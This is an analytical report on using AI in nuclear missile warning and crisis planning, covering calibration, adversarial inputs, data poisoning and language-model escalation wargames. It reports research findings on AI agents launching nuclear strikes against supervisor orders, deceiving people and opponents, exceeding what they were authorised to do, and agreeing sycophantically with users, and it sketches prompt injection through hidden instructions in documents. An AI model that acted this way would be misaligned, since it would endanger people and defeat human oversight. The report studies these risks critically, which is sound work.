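A model learns whatever patterns its training examples share, so its answers can go wrong without any outward sign when the data change. Suppose engineers train a classifier on ten years of infrared recordings from one satellite, which is then replaced by one with sharper detectors. Glints that used to blur into the clouds now appear as small bright points. In the old recordings such points were nearly always rockets, so the classifier may mistake the glints for launches. John Stengel of Northrop Grumman, which makes the Space Force's false-track filter, told C4ISRNET that sensors produce more false tracks as they become more sensitive.

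Wildfire detection is a close civilian parallel. *On-Orbit Real-Time Wildfire Detection Under On-Board Constraints* (2026) describes how fire-detection programs compare each spot in an infrared image with its surroundings, then apply rules to rule out sun glint and hot surfaces. Burning pixels are so rare that a test sample with equal numbers of fires and non-fires would have overstated the performance of a new learned detector, so its developers scored it on the full mix of data. Missile-warning models need to be scored the same way. Fires are a much easier problem in other ways, because they happen every day, can burn for hours, and can be confirmed by people on the ground.

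No recordings of a mass missile attack exist. Intelligence analysts who want to predict an attack before launch also lack data. In *A Stable Nuclear Future*, Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) point out that there are no data on what reliably precedes a pre-emptive nuclear strike. They argue that machine learning could at best report that an adversary's behaviour was unusual.

The usual remedy is simulation. Space Systems Command's *ASSET Powers the Future of Physics-Based Data Simulation* describes the Space Force's main simulator, ASSET, which calculates the image that a given infrared sensor would record of a given scene, including the effects of the sensor's flaws. Because the simulator places the missile in the scene, every image is correctly labeled. Even developers with access to classified data report using ASSET for up to 90% of their work. When a new wide-field satellite sensor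 went into orbit in 2022, software built on simulated data needed only minor changes, which saved more than six months. This result is encouraging, but it comes from a press release about an award and concerns how soon the software was ready, not how often it mistakes an odd cloud for a missile.

Independent evidence is less favourable to simulation. *Training with synthetic data for drone detection in thermal imagery* (Liiv, Soodla and colleagues, 2026) generated 20,000 artificial thermal images of drones, trained detectors of three designs on them, and tested the detectors on 3,000 real images. For two of the designs, training on the artificial images worked no better than training on 100 real ones. The third did better with the artificial images, but only because it learned almost nothing from 100 real ones. Detectors did best when they trained on the artificial images first and then on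 the 100 real ones. The best of these scored about 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 1 that accounts for both finding a drone and locating it precisely.

Liiv and colleagues also looked for the cause. Real drones heat up unevenly, and a measure of sharp thermal edges was over four times higher in the real images than in the artificial ones. The real images also differed substantially between cameras. These results apply only partly to missile warning. The team's image generators imitate the look of thermal pictures, whereas ASSET calculates the physics, and the team's cameras pointed up at small drones. The researchers also didn't repeat their training runs to see how much the scores varied by chance. The finding most likely to hold for satellites is that a small amount of real data from the same sensor helps a great deal. The Space Force can collect some of this data for ordinary launches.

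Nobody can yet say how much a simulated attack differs from a real one. But researchers could measure the gap between simulation and reality for launches that do happen, by training a model on simulated launches and testing it on recordings of real ones that its developers have never had access to. Engineers could usefully record that gap for each sensor and missile type, and update the record whenever a new satellite enters service. A second simulator, built by a separate team, would also be worth funding. The ASSET simulator supports at least five missile-warning and tracking programmes, so a mistake in its physics could cause correlated false alarms in all of them.

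### Confidence scores

A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 90% of the alerts it scores at 90% should be real. In 1983, the Soviet satellite system gave its false alarm the "highest" confidence, according to Horowitz and colleagues, while Petrov put the odds at 50/50.

The standard measure is expected calibration error. Testers sort the alerts into groups with similar confidence, find the gap in each group between the average confidence and the share of alerts that were real, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

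ECE = Σ (nₘ / n) × |rₘ − cₘ|

Here n is the total number of alerts, nₘ is the number in group m, rₘ is the share of those that were real, and cₘ is their average confidence. A made-up test with 100 alerts shows the calculation.

| Group | Alerts | Average confidence | Real alerts | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High confidence | 60 | 95% | 48 (80%) | 15 points |
| Medium confidence | 40 | 60% | 22 (55%) | 5 points |

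The error is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05, or 0.11, so the stated confidence is off by 11 percentage points on average.

Expected calibration error can be badly misleading for missile warning because it is an average over all frames. Suppose a model examines a million infrared frames, none of which shows a missile. It gives 999,990 of them a 0% chance of showing one and the other ten, which contain sun glint, a 99% chance. Its expected calibration error is only about 0.00001, even though every alarm was false. Testers should therefore calculate the error for the alarms alone.

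Large networks tend to be overconfident. The simplest fix, temperature scaling, divides the model's raw score by a constant before converting it into a probability. Engineers choose the constant that makes the probabilities best match the outcomes in data held back from training. A constant of 2, for instance, lowers a probability of 99% to 91%. The method takes little compute and does not change the ranking of the alerts, but it is valid only for data similar to the held-back data.

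A model's confidence scores can become unreliable even if only the proportion of real missiles changes. Suppose half the tracks in the held-out data were real missiles, and the model's 99% confidence was correct on that data, which means odds of 99 to 1. In service, the Space Force has about 1,200 false events for each real one. If missiles and false tracks otherwise look the same as before, the odds fall to 99 to 1,200, and an alert marked 99% has only an 8% chance of being real. Engineers can correct for this if they know the new ratio, but they wouldn't know it in a crisis.

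Fusing data from several sources can make errors worse. If two sources each give a 90% chance of a missile, starting from even odds, a fusion model that treats them as independent will output a 99% chance. If both are reacting to the same fault, the correct probability is no higher than 90%.

### Unfamiliar inputs

Like designers of missile warning systems, astronomers who search for radio signals from other civilisations have to train detectors for something nobody has observed. Imran (2026), in *Missed Detections and False Alarms in a CNN Technosignature Detector*, trained a standard image-recognition network on simulated alien signals and then froze it. He set its alarm threshold so that 1% of signal-free recordings would trigger it, and it raised four false alarms on 300 clean recordings, close to the intended rate. He then added 15,000 artificial signals, in ten shapes and at five levels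 of brightness, to real telescope recordings. Some of these signals imitated interference from Earth, and one type of interference set off the detector 63% of the time.

The detector also got worse at finding real signals as they grew brighter. Its detection rate for narrow lines like those it had trained on fell from 59% to 9%. A missile-warning model could similarly miss a huge plume because it is brighter than anything in the training data, a failure few engineers would think to test for.

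A military detector could fail for the same reason as the one Imran tested, whose threshold was correct for familiar recordings but gave no protection against unfamiliar ones. The 63% figure does not apply to military detectors, which ought to be far better. Imran worked alone and used a public competition model, trained once, that found only 55% of the signals it was designed to find.

Several methods are meant to detect unfamiliar inputs. Imran's survey of them begins with a 2017 observation that a network's top confidence tends to be lower on inputs unlike its training data. A later approach uses the numbers inside the network as a kind of summary of each image. The summaries of training images of rocket plumes form one cluster, and those of clouds form another. If a new image's summary lies far from every cluster, the software marks the image as unfamiliar. None of the telescope searches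 that Imran cites uses any of these methods.

Software that detects unfamiliar inputs is difficult to use in missile warning because a real mass attack would also be unfamiliar. If the software suppresses the alarm when inputs are strange, it may suppress a real warning. If it raises an alarm instead, every new satellite will cause a false one. The sensible response is to send the raw readings to a person with a note that the model's score is unreliable. It would be useful for researchers to develop a monitor and measure both kinds of mistake, using harmless anomalies such as failed detectors and simulated attacks that differ from those in the training data. It may well be impossible to distinguish harmless anomalies from attacks using a single sensor's images.

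### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a firmer measure of uncertainty than a confidence score because it produces a set of possible answers, with a guarantee about how often the set contains the right one.

Engineers start with past tracks that the model did not train on and whose correct labels they know. They give each track a strangeness score, for example one minus the probability that the model assigned to the correct label. For a 95% guarantee with n tracks, they set the limit at the kth smallest score, where k is 0.95 × (n + 1), rounded up. With 99 tracks, that is the 95th smallest. For a new track, the software computes a score for each possible label and keeps the labels whose scores are within the limit. It may keep only "missile", only "not a missile", both, which means the model cannot distinguish between them, or neither, which means the track fits neither label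 well.

The guarantee holds because, if the new track comes from the same source as the 99 old ones, its strangeness score is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 places in the combined order. It therefore has at least a 95% chance of falling in the first 95, in which case the set contains the correct label. This is true even if the model is poor, though a poor model will answer "both" more often.

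The argument requires old and new tracks to be interchangeable, and distribution shift breaks this condition. If a new satellite makes every track look a little stranger, 30% of the new scores might exceed the limit instead of 5%. The set would then contain the right answer only 70% of the time, while the display still showed 95%. Statisticians can repair the guarantee by giving more weight to old tracks that resemble the new ones, but they need to know how much more common each kind of track has become, and nobody could supply that figure for an attack.

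Even if conditions stay the same, conformal prediction's 95% guarantee may not hold for missiles, because it is an average over all tracks. With 1,200 false tracks for each real one, software could leave out the correct label for every missile and still include it for more than 99.9% of tracks. Setting a separate limit using only real missiles would fix this, but a 99.9% guarantee would then need at least 999 recorded missiles, which would take about 15 years to collect at the Space Force's current rate. Archives and wars might supply them sooner, though most would be quite unlike the missiles in a nuclear attack. Conformal prediction is therefore most useful in peacetime, for deciding which tracks an analyst should look at first. A worthwhile project would add an alarm that warns when recent tracks no longer rank evenly among the old ones, a direct sign that the guarantee no longer holds.

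### Deliberate deception

An adversarial input exploits the way a model adds up many small pieces of evidence. A very simple model might multiply the brightness of each of 10,000 pixels by a weight of plus or minus 0.025 and sum the results. An attacker who changes every pixel by 2% of full brightness, up or down to match the sign of its weight, shifts the total by 5. This raises the model's confidence in a missile from 12% to 95%, though a person would barely notice the change to the image. Deep networks are more complicated but have much the same weakness. Horowitz and colleagues wrote in 2019 that there was no known solution, and *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems* (Saltini, 2025) still judges the defences inadequate.

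An enemy outside the warning network, however, can't edit pixels and would have to alter the scene itself with heat sources, decoys or jamming. A finely tuned pattern would probably not survive the atmosphere and the satellite's changing view, so crude imitation is the more realistic worry. The interference in Imran's experiment was not tuned to the model, but it still worked more than half the time because it resembled the training signals.

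Radio astronomers point the telescope at a star, then away, then back, because a signal from the star should vanish when the telescope turns away and interference from Earth should not. Imran explains that the detector received only the recordings made while the telescope pointed at the star, so it could not tell the two apart. Imran later tried adding a simple on-off comparison, but it removed genuine signals at the same rate as false ones. Radar provides a similar check in missile warning, because a decoy that gives off the right heat must also climb like a missile to pass it. A classifier that uses only infrared data cannot make this check.

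The main defence within the model is adversarial training, in which engineers repeatedly search for the small image changes that most increase the model's error and add the altered images to the training data. This helps against the kinds of change they searched for. Another method, randomised smoothing, provides a mathematical guarantee. The software makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, classifies them all and takes the majority answer. If the noise has standard deviation σ and at least a share p of noisy copies would get that answer, no alteration smaller than σ × Φ⁻¹(p) can change it, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. An alteration's size is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. With σ at 0.25 and p at 99%, the limit is 0.58. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, this covers a change of 0.005 in each of 10,000 pixels, but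 not a flare that turns one dark pixel fully bright.

Guarantees of this kind cover changes to pixels, but an enemy would alter the physical scene that the sensors observe. Commanders would find a physical limit more useful, such as the number, brightness and duration of false heat sources that the infrared model and the radar check can withstand together. Any tests of real warning systems against such deception are presumably classified.

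### Data poisoning

In data poisoning, an attacker adds training examples that teach the model to link a rare pattern with the wrong answer. The model then performs normally in every test that lacks the pattern, so a good score on such tests doesn't show that the model is free of poisoning.

A rival could tamper with training data in several ways. Stengel says that as new foreign weapons appear, engineers will add them to the training scenarios for Northrop Grumman's filter. Each update gives a rival another chance to tamper with the data. The drone detectors in the Liiv study show how much public material can go into a military model. The researchers started with networks already trained on a public image collection, downloaded backgrounds from two stock-photo sites, processed them with two publicly known generative models, and took their real thermal images from six public datasets. Nothing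 suggests that anyone tampered with this material, but checking all of it would be a large job. A rival can also influence the training data without breaking into any system, because it decides what its own test launches look like.

Bad data can also come from loyal staff. In the 1980s the KGB ran a computer program called VRYAN, which calculated whether the United States was close to decisive military superiority. Horowitz and colleagues recount that intelligence officers tended to submit reports that matched their leaders' fears, and that the program's output then reinforced those fears.

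Defenders can record where each item of training data came from and store a digital fingerprint that reveals any later change. They can also search for examples that differ from others with the same label, or train several models on separate parts of the data and see where their outputs differ. None of these methods proves that a model has no hidden trigger.

Even the suspicion that data has been poisoned may do damage. Drawing on interviews and a tabletop exercise, Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues (2023) warn in *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* that poisoned data could lead to inadvertent escalation, or to paralysis as leaders stop believing their own systems. A practical research goal would therefore be a check that crews can run in seconds to confirm that they are using the approved model, along with an older version, trained on separately stored data, as a fallback.

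### Finding out why an alarm went off

In 1980 engineers could trace the false missile counts to a failing chip, but an alarm from a learned model usually can't be explained by any single one of its millions of adjustable numbers. Suppose an analyst receives a 97% alert for a track over the North Pacific. The analyst can't tell from the score whether the model detected an object accelerating like a rocket, in which case the alert should be passed on, or reacted to a bright streak at the edge of the detector, in which case the analyst should check the satellite.

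Heat maps are the most common research tool for explaining a model's score. Grad-CAM, a widely used technique, calculates how strongly each region of an image affects the score and colours the image to show this. Imran applied it to 72 of his examples. The detector had missed one family of signals because it scored them too low, even though the heat maps showed that it had reacted along their paths. A heat map can therefore highlight the right place when the model's answer is wrong. His maps were also coarse, with each cell covering 16 frequency channels, while the signals were only one or two channels wide. A missile plume may fill just a few pixels of a satellite image, in which case a similarly coarse map could not separate it from a glint next to it.

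The maps also need testing, since they can look convincing even when they have little to do with how the model works. Imran included two checks. In the first, he erased the region that the map marked as important and measured whether the score fell further than when he erased random regions. In the second, he scrambled the network's internal numbers and checked whether the map changed. If the map stays the same, it reflects the picture rather than how the model processes it.

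Saltini argues that no technique can make a large model interpretable without some loss of performance. This is a fair claim about models that engineers keep simple so that people can understand them. It is less convincing for methods that explain a model after training, because they do not change its accuracy, although their explanations may be false.

Horowitz and colleagues suggest a simpler solution to part of the problem, which is to show operators what the sensor measured, although this adds a step for them. They note that the Soviet display in 1983 showed "launch" and "missile strike", although the satellite had measured only a flash. A warning tool could similarly report an object's speed, altitude and brightness, whether radar was in a position to confirm it, and which archived events it most resembles. Learned models could make those measurements, and a short, readable rule could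 combine them. Researchers could use existing recordings to find out whether this design would detect as many missiles as an opaque model, and they should do so before anyone buys the opaque version.

### Could AI reduce false alarms or buy time?

The case for using AI in missile warning appears strong because computers don't tire as people do, and a model can compare thousands of tracks with every launch on record. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, expect AI fusion to reduce false alarms and speed up the confirmation of real threats, though they infer this from official statements, not tests. Horowitz and colleagues see similar benefits and add that better information could reassure leaders that no attack is coming, but they call many of the gains speculative.

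The most specific claim is that Northrop Grumman's filter removes 80% of the false tracks from SBIRS, a group of American infrared warning satellites, with operational use planned for 2025 (Reim, *New Northrop Algorithms To Reduce SBIRS False Missile Tracks By 80%*). No independent test is publicly known. If the figure is right and applies to the whole workload, operators would have about 240 false events for each real one instead of 1,200.

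An 80% reduction means little without the number of real missiles that the filter rejected. Imran makes the same point about telescope filters, since one that removes 99% of the interference might be rejecting everything. He cites a 2026 study by Zhao and colleagues that tested for this and lost none of 294 simulated signals, but all the signals were of the expected kind. By the rule of three, showing that a missile filter rejects fewer than 1% of real launches would require about 300 launches without a mistake. At the current launch rate, that would take between four and five years, unless testers can replay old recordings.

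How a tool handles the tracks its filter rejects also matters. Space Systems Command describes a tool that would show operators fewer false events. Stengel describes one that still shows them doubtful tracks but labels these as not looking like real missiles. Hiding tracks saves more work, but a mistake could conceal a launch. Labelling them is safer if operators keep reading the labels critically.

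Reducing false tracks would not necessarily reduce dangerous alarms, because operators already dismiss routine false alarms. Filtering satellite data would not have prevented the false alarms of 1979 and 1980, which began in the computers. Advocates who claim that AI makes unintended war less likely would have to show that the complete system catches such computer errors without rejecting simulated attacks.

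AI could shorten processing and assessment, but not the wait for a missile to rise above the radar horizon. If it reduced NORAD's first assessment from Blair's estimate of three minutes to one, the president would have about eight minutes to decide instead of six. Trials could test whether AI speeds up assessment by giving crews the same recorded events with and without the tool and measuring how long they take to reach a correct assessment. That measurement would have to include the time crews spend deciding whether to trust the tool's output.

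Governments might use a better detector to miss fewer attacks rather than to reduce false alarms. Horowitz and colleagues report that Chinese officials worry more about missing a real attack than about a false alarm, because they fear a surprise strike that could destroy their forces. A state with this worry could lower the new detector's alarm threshold until it produced as many false alarms as the old one.

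## Technical problems in language models used for planning and advice

Language models that give advice in a crisis are harder to evaluate than missile-warning classifiers, even though they are further removed from the use of weapons. A missile-warning classifier has one narrow task, and operators usually learn soon afterwards whether its output was correct. Crisis advice can't be checked this way, because two experienced officials can read the same file and recommend different things, and events will test at most one of the recommendations.

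A language model can affect a nuclear decision without having launch authority. Suppose a hostile state moves its mobile missiles out of their shelters, and 400 reports about it arrive overnight. A model condenses them into two pages but omits that the same units hold an exercise every autumn, which a dozen of the reports mention. When planners ask for possible responses, the model lists five, with a nuclear alert second and a private message to the other government last. They then ask it for a draft plan for the alert, and by morning the alert has a timetable while the message is still one line. The president chooses freely, and a human is in the loop throughout, but the model has influenced the choice through the summary, the list and the draft plan.

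The American military is building systems through which this could happen. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a Pentagon strategy for linking all US forces, in which AI organises and analyses incoming information for commanders. One of the strategy's five lines of effort is to integrate nuclear command, control and communications. Computer Weekly's article on a wargame, *AI chooses nuclear escalation in 95% of simulated crises*, adds that much of the US military uses the language model Claude every day, together with the Maven targeting system. Neither fact shows that a language model has contributed to a nuclear plan.

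### Confabulation, omission and agreement

A language model predicts likely text, so it can produce a false sentence as readily as a true one. If someone asks which brigade operates a certain missile, a model trained on text about many brigades can give a plausible number even if the answer was not in that text. The Federation of American Scientists memo stresses that models present such confabulations confidently, so readers can't detect them from the tone of a summary. The problem is presumably worse for secret subjects, because the training text contains little about them.

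Small error rates add up over a long document. If a summary makes 40 factual statements and each has an independent 99% chance of being true, the chance that at least one is false is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33%. Over ten such summaries, that chance rises to about 98%.

Omissions are harder to find than invented facts, which a reader can find by looking for their source. The two-page summary above would mislead the planners about the missiles even if every sentence in it were true. A model can also count the same evidence more than once. If three agencies each report the same intercepted phone call, a summary that describes "three reports" of an imminent attack presents one piece of evidence as three.

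Models also tend to agree with the user, which researchers call sycophancy. One likely cause is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a late stage of training in which people rate a model's answers and the training makes highly rated kinds of answer more common. People often give good ratings to answers that support their own opinion. If one planner asks why the missile movement looks like preparation for war and another asks why it looks like an exercise, the model will probably give each of them supporting reasons. Each may then believe that an independent source has confirmed their original view. The KGB's VRYAN program reinforced Soviet leaders' fears in much the same way.

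There is little public evidence on sycophancy in nuclear advice. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a project of the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, comes close to measuring it. Every question about arms control and about whether a state should acquire nuclear weapons includes a local official's opinion. But the benchmark has no version of those questions without an opinion, so its results can't show whether the models were following the official.

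### Escalation experiments from 2024 to 2026

Most public evidence about language models and nuclear war comes from simulated crises. The Pentagon tested five language models on military planning in 2023, and the first well-known academic experiment followed in January 2024. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had a single model run all eight fictional countries in each simulation. They compared GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama 2 Chat and a version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training.

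Each simulation lasted 14 turns, with one turn representing a day. In each turn, a country could take up to three actions from a list of 27, ranging from trade agreements to nuclear attack, and send any number of messages. Another model summarized the consequences. The simulations began with an invasion, a cyberattack or no conflict. The researchers told the models that their actions would have real consequences and did not mention that the world was simulated.

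All five models escalated, often in sudden jumps that were hard to predict, and most did so even from the peaceful start. They tended to build up arms against each other and, in rare cases, used nuclear weapons. Fujimoto and Benz point out that peaceful actions were more common than escalatory ones. These models are now several generations old, so the experiment is useful mainly for its design, which later researchers developed further.

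*Nuclear Deployed!* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied autonomous agents whose goals of being helpful, harmless and honest conflicted. According to Fujimoto and Benz's summary, it tested 12 newer models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and the reasoning model o1. The agents took catastrophic actions and deceived people without being told to, and better reasoning did not reduce the risk. Some agents launched a nuclear strike against their supervisor's orders.

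Language models can disobey orders as well as give bad advice, and they do so outside wargames too. In several tests during 2026, AI agents exceeded what people had authorised. A planning model that can only return text has little opportunity to do this, but an agent with access to email and tasking systems has more. If asked to draft a request to move a satellite, the agent might send it, and an adversary who saw the satellite move could take it as preparation for an attack. An enemy could also try to make the agent send such a request by hiding instructions in a document it reads. Nobody can yet guarantee that training will prevent this behaviour, so engineers should not give the agent the ability to send anything.

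Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran the most detailed of the escalation experiments, reported in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). He had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for 21 games and 329 turns in total. Nine games could run for up to 40 turns, and the other 12 had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns.

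In every turn, both models assessed the situation and predicted the opponent's next move. They then announced an intention and privately chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the opponent's capital and cities. Both sides moved simultaneously. To imitate accidents, the software had a 5% to 15% chance of replacing a choice at the nuclear level with a more extreme one.

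The table gives the share of each model's 14 appearances in which it reached a given level. A model's game against itself counts as two appearances.

| Model | Tactical nuclear use | Strategic nuclear threat | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The 14% for GPT-5.2 represents two games. In both, the model chose a lower level, which the accident rule then raised. Gemini chose all-out war once. No model chose any of the eight concessions on the list, even when it was losing badly. The mildest action any model took was returning to its starting positions, which made up about 7% of choices.

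Of the models tested, GPT-5.2 changed its behavior most between games with and without a deadline. In games without one, it reached the tactical level in one of six appearances and lost all four games against other models. With a deadline, it reached that level in all eight appearances and won six. A planner who tested it only in games without a deadline would have thought it cautious.

Payne also reports deliberate deception. Claude's actions matched its announcements 84% of the time when the stakes were low, but in the middle range of escalation, 70% of the time it went further than it had announced. The game's design encouraged this by having models make a public statement and take a private action, and bluffing is normal in such games. The finding shows that models can mislead an opponent when the rules allow it. The experiment did not test whether a model would mislead the official it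 is advising.

### What the 95% figure counts

News reports differ on what happened in 95% of the games, partly because the paper uses the figure for two different things. Payne writes that both sides made nuclear signals in 95% of games, and later that 95% of games involved tactical nuclear use. Both figures correspond to 20 games out of 21. Computer Weekly first reports nuclear strikes in 95% of scenarios, later applies the figure to signalling, and attributes Gemini's 79% to GPT-5.2. The headline of OECD's *AI Models Consistently Escalate to Nuclear War in Simulated Military Scenarios* (2026) is less accurate, since models reached all-out nuclear war three times in the whole tournament, and only once by choice.

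Even the figure for tactical use may be too high. The paper gives each action a number, which the models could not see, and counts everything from 450 upwards as tactical use. But the actions numbered 850 and 950 are threats to destroy cities. Payne mentions three such threats made before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. If no weapon was used later in those games, the games should not count as cases of nuclear use.

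### Playing a leader and advising one

Payne's experiment had language models make nuclear decisions, with a rival to beat and a personal reputation to protect, although he writes that nobody proposes giving them that role. An adviser instead sets out the choices for someone else. Rivera and colleagues considered advice a likelier and safer use, but warned that busy officials might carry out a model's proposals with little thought.

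The rules of Payne's game also rewarded escalation. Each turn, the side that took the more extreme action gained territory in proportion to the difference, and a large enough lead won the game. A threat against cities gained little until someone had used a nuclear weapon. The models were not given these formulas, but they received the territorial results after every turn and could learn from them, so their refusal to make concessions may show only that they were trying to win.

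The written scenarios pushed in the same direction. The first-strike scenario told each model that whoever struck first would probably survive and that success required decisive nuclear action. Gemini deliberately chose all-out war only once, in that scenario, which was roughly what the text recommended. The briefing for one of the two leaders described his style as "intuitive with bravado". Gemini, which Payne nicknamed "The Madman", repeated the phrase when explaining its strategy in that role.

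Payne answers this criticism by noting that the models swapped sides and behaved differently with the same briefings. This is good evidence that the models differ from one another, but it does not show how much any of them would escalate with a neutral briefing, because all three received the same encouragement.

The effect of deadlines is uncertain for a similar reason. The games with deadlines used different scenarios from those without, and some of them also threatened the player with destruction. Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios. He mentions earlier rounds in which GPT-5.2 held back in the first-strike scenario when no deadline was enforced, which supports his explanation, but his list of the 21 games includes no such round. The sample is also small, and some of the paper's numbers are inconsistent. For example, it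 gives the share of tactical-level actions after which opponents backed down as 18% in one place and 14% in another.

Neither Payne nor Rivera and colleagues had people play the games they gave the models, so nobody can tell whether the models are unusually aggressive or the games would make anyone aggressive. The second possibility is serious because, in 2021 research that Rivera and colleagues cite, wargames with heavy computer automation led to nuclear use more often than other wargames.

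In 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with national security experts in a US-China crisis scenario that had no nuclear options. Payne describes the models as significantly more aggressive than the experts, while Jensen and colleagues write only that the models can be more aggressive. The comparison is now two years old and does not cover the decision that matters most here, whether to use nuclear weapons.

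### Models asked for a recommendation

The benchmark by Jensen and colleagues, published in August 2026, comes closer to the advisory role. International relations specialists wrote 151 short scenarios, 76 of them about a crisis that could escalate. Eight models, including GPT-5.2, had to recommend an action to a named state. In the escalation scenarios, they could choose no escalation, the threat or use of conventional force, or the threat or use of nuclear force. The researchers asked every question five times and collected about 380,000 answers.

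Each model recommended nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers on escalation. Nuclear threats were more common, at 8% to 22% depending on the model. Payne's much higher figure of 95% counts whole games, in which the two sides made about 31 choices on average, rather than single answers. One of his tables lists 28 choices at level 450 or above that had a following turn, and final turns could add at most 42 more. Choices at or above that level, which include threats against cities, therefore made up between 4% and 11% of the total of about 650.

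If a model recommends nuclear use in 2% of its answers, and the answers are independent, the chance of at least one such recommendation in 31 answers is 1 − 0.98³¹, or about 47%. This is only an illustration, because real answers about one crisis would not be independent. But staff in a long crisis might consult a model hundreds of times, so even a low rate per answer could make at least one recommendation of nuclear use likely.

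Part of the remaining difference may come from the advisory role, but it may equally come from the scenarios, the scoring or the available actions, which also differ between the two experiments. The benchmark is therefore not a replication of Payne's study. A proper test of the role would use the same scenario and list of actions throughout, and change only whether the model decides or advises.

The list of actions offered to the models also affects the benchmark's results. In a follow-up check, Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a small sample of questions. Models chose it in 19% of answers on escalation and in 14 of 24 answers on arms control, and all 14 of those answers proposed cooperating under certain conditions. In the main test, Gemini and GLM-4.7 had declined to cooperate on arms control about 70% of the time. Some of those refusals probably reflect the lack of a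 conditional option more than opposition to arms control.

### Sensitivity to repetition, wording and circumstances

The models' inconsistency is the most troubling result for anyone who wants to use them as advisers. All five runs gave the same recommendation for only 43% of the escalation questions. For 24%, a model recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in some runs and something milder in others. This happened on 42% of the questions for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 13% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

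Some of this variation comes from the order of the options, which Jensen and colleagues reshuffled on every run. When Llama 4 Maverick had two options on arms control, it picked whichever came second 65% of the time. The rest comes from randomness in how a model selects words. Engineers can turn this randomness off and get the same answer to the same question every time. That would only hide the inconsistency, because a slightly different question could still produce a different answer.

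A model can be consistent without being cautious. Gemini gave the most consistent answers on escalation, but it also recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of those answers.

Recommendations also varied with the state the model was advising. In otherwise identical scenarios, the average rate of nuclear threats and use was 31% for North Korea and 10% for the United States. The difference may be reasonable, because states have different forces and doctrines. In the follow-up check, a quarter of the answers for China mentioned its policy of never using nuclear weapons first. The benchmark alone cannot show how much of the difference is sound strategy and how much is stereotype.

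To test framing, the researchers added one sentence saying that the state's survival was in danger and another that raised a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response. The rate of nuclear recommendations rose by about eight percentage points for DeepSeek and four each for GPT-5.2 and GLM. The other five models showed no significant change. The benchmark did not test deadlines, so it neither confirms nor contradicts Payne's finding about GPT-5.2. Jensen and colleagues also cite a study by Touchent in which some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English. This would matter to allies who use the same model in different languages.

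### Research on models as advisers

The most useful experiment would measure how a model changes the papers that reach a decision-maker. Researchers could give two groups of planners the same file of invented intelligence and let only one group use the model. The file would contain facts known to matter, such as the yearly exercise in the earlier example. Graders who did not know which group had written each paper would record which of those facts it kept and which options it left out. The trial should use the complete system that planners would have, because a model with its own instructions, documents and tools may behave differently from the basic version, as Jensen and colleagues note.

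Experts should also answer the benchmark's questions. They will disagree, so researchers would need many of them, and the result would be a range of expert opinion instead of one right answer. That range would still show whether a model that recommends nuclear threats 20% of the time is unusual compared with the experts. The same experts could take the five-run consistency test, with the runs spread over several months.

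Tests of consistency should change one thing at a time. The same scenario could appear with and without a deadline, in two languages, or with the user's opinion reversed. The most important measure is how often such a change switches the recommendation between conventional and nuclear action. Five runs are too few to measure this. A model that switches 45% of the time still has a 5% chance of giving the same answer in all five, so showing that switches are rare takes hundreds of runs. Jensen and colleagues do not say how much inconsistency is acceptable, so whoever funds such a test should set a limit before seeing the results.

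Work on traceable sources would address confabulation and double counting. Each statement in a summary would link to the passage that supports it. Simple software can confirm that the passage exists, but a person or a second model must judge whether it supports the statement. The links should go back to the original evidence, so that three reports of one phone call appear as one source. The tool could also list the reports that contributed nothing to the summary, to make omissions visible. Researchers could measure whether analysts find planted omissions faster with the list.

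Models' stated uncertainty needs the same kind of testing. Payne asked his models to rate their confidence in each forecast as high, medium or low, a scale too coarse to check calibration properly. Between 6% and 11% of their forecasts badly underestimated the opponent. Stating doubt did not always make a model more careful. In one game, Claude wrote that it might be giving too little weight to the risks of escalation, and in the same turn it threatened to destroy the enemy's cities.

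Researchers should ask models for numerical probabilities, compare these with actual outcomes, and check whether a model's recommendations become more cautious as its stated uncertainty grows. The forecasts should concern events after the model's training ended. Famous crises make poor test questions because their outcomes are already in the model's training data.

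## Human operators who rely on AI under time pressure

A human-in-the-loop rule requires a person to take an action, such as pressing a key or reading out a code, before a system carries out the next step. The action reflects that person's own judgment only if they have time to think, information that did not come from the machine, and enough authority to disagree with it.

Suppose an AI tool reports 40 incoming missiles, and a warning crew has about three minutes to state its confidence in the report. Reading the display and joining the conference call take two minutes, which leaves about one to assess the warning. If the tool also supplies the satellite and radar pictures, the crew has no independent source to check it against. An officer who reports low confidence must contradict an expensive system in front of generals. The officer can meet the requirement to state a confidence level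 by repeating what the tool reported.

Faster analysis may not give people more time to decide. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) summarises a workshop where some participants feared it could leave them less time, because leaders who receive an analysis sooner may feel pressed to decide sooner. Participants also noted that a state can gain decision time in other ways, some possibly less risky than AI.

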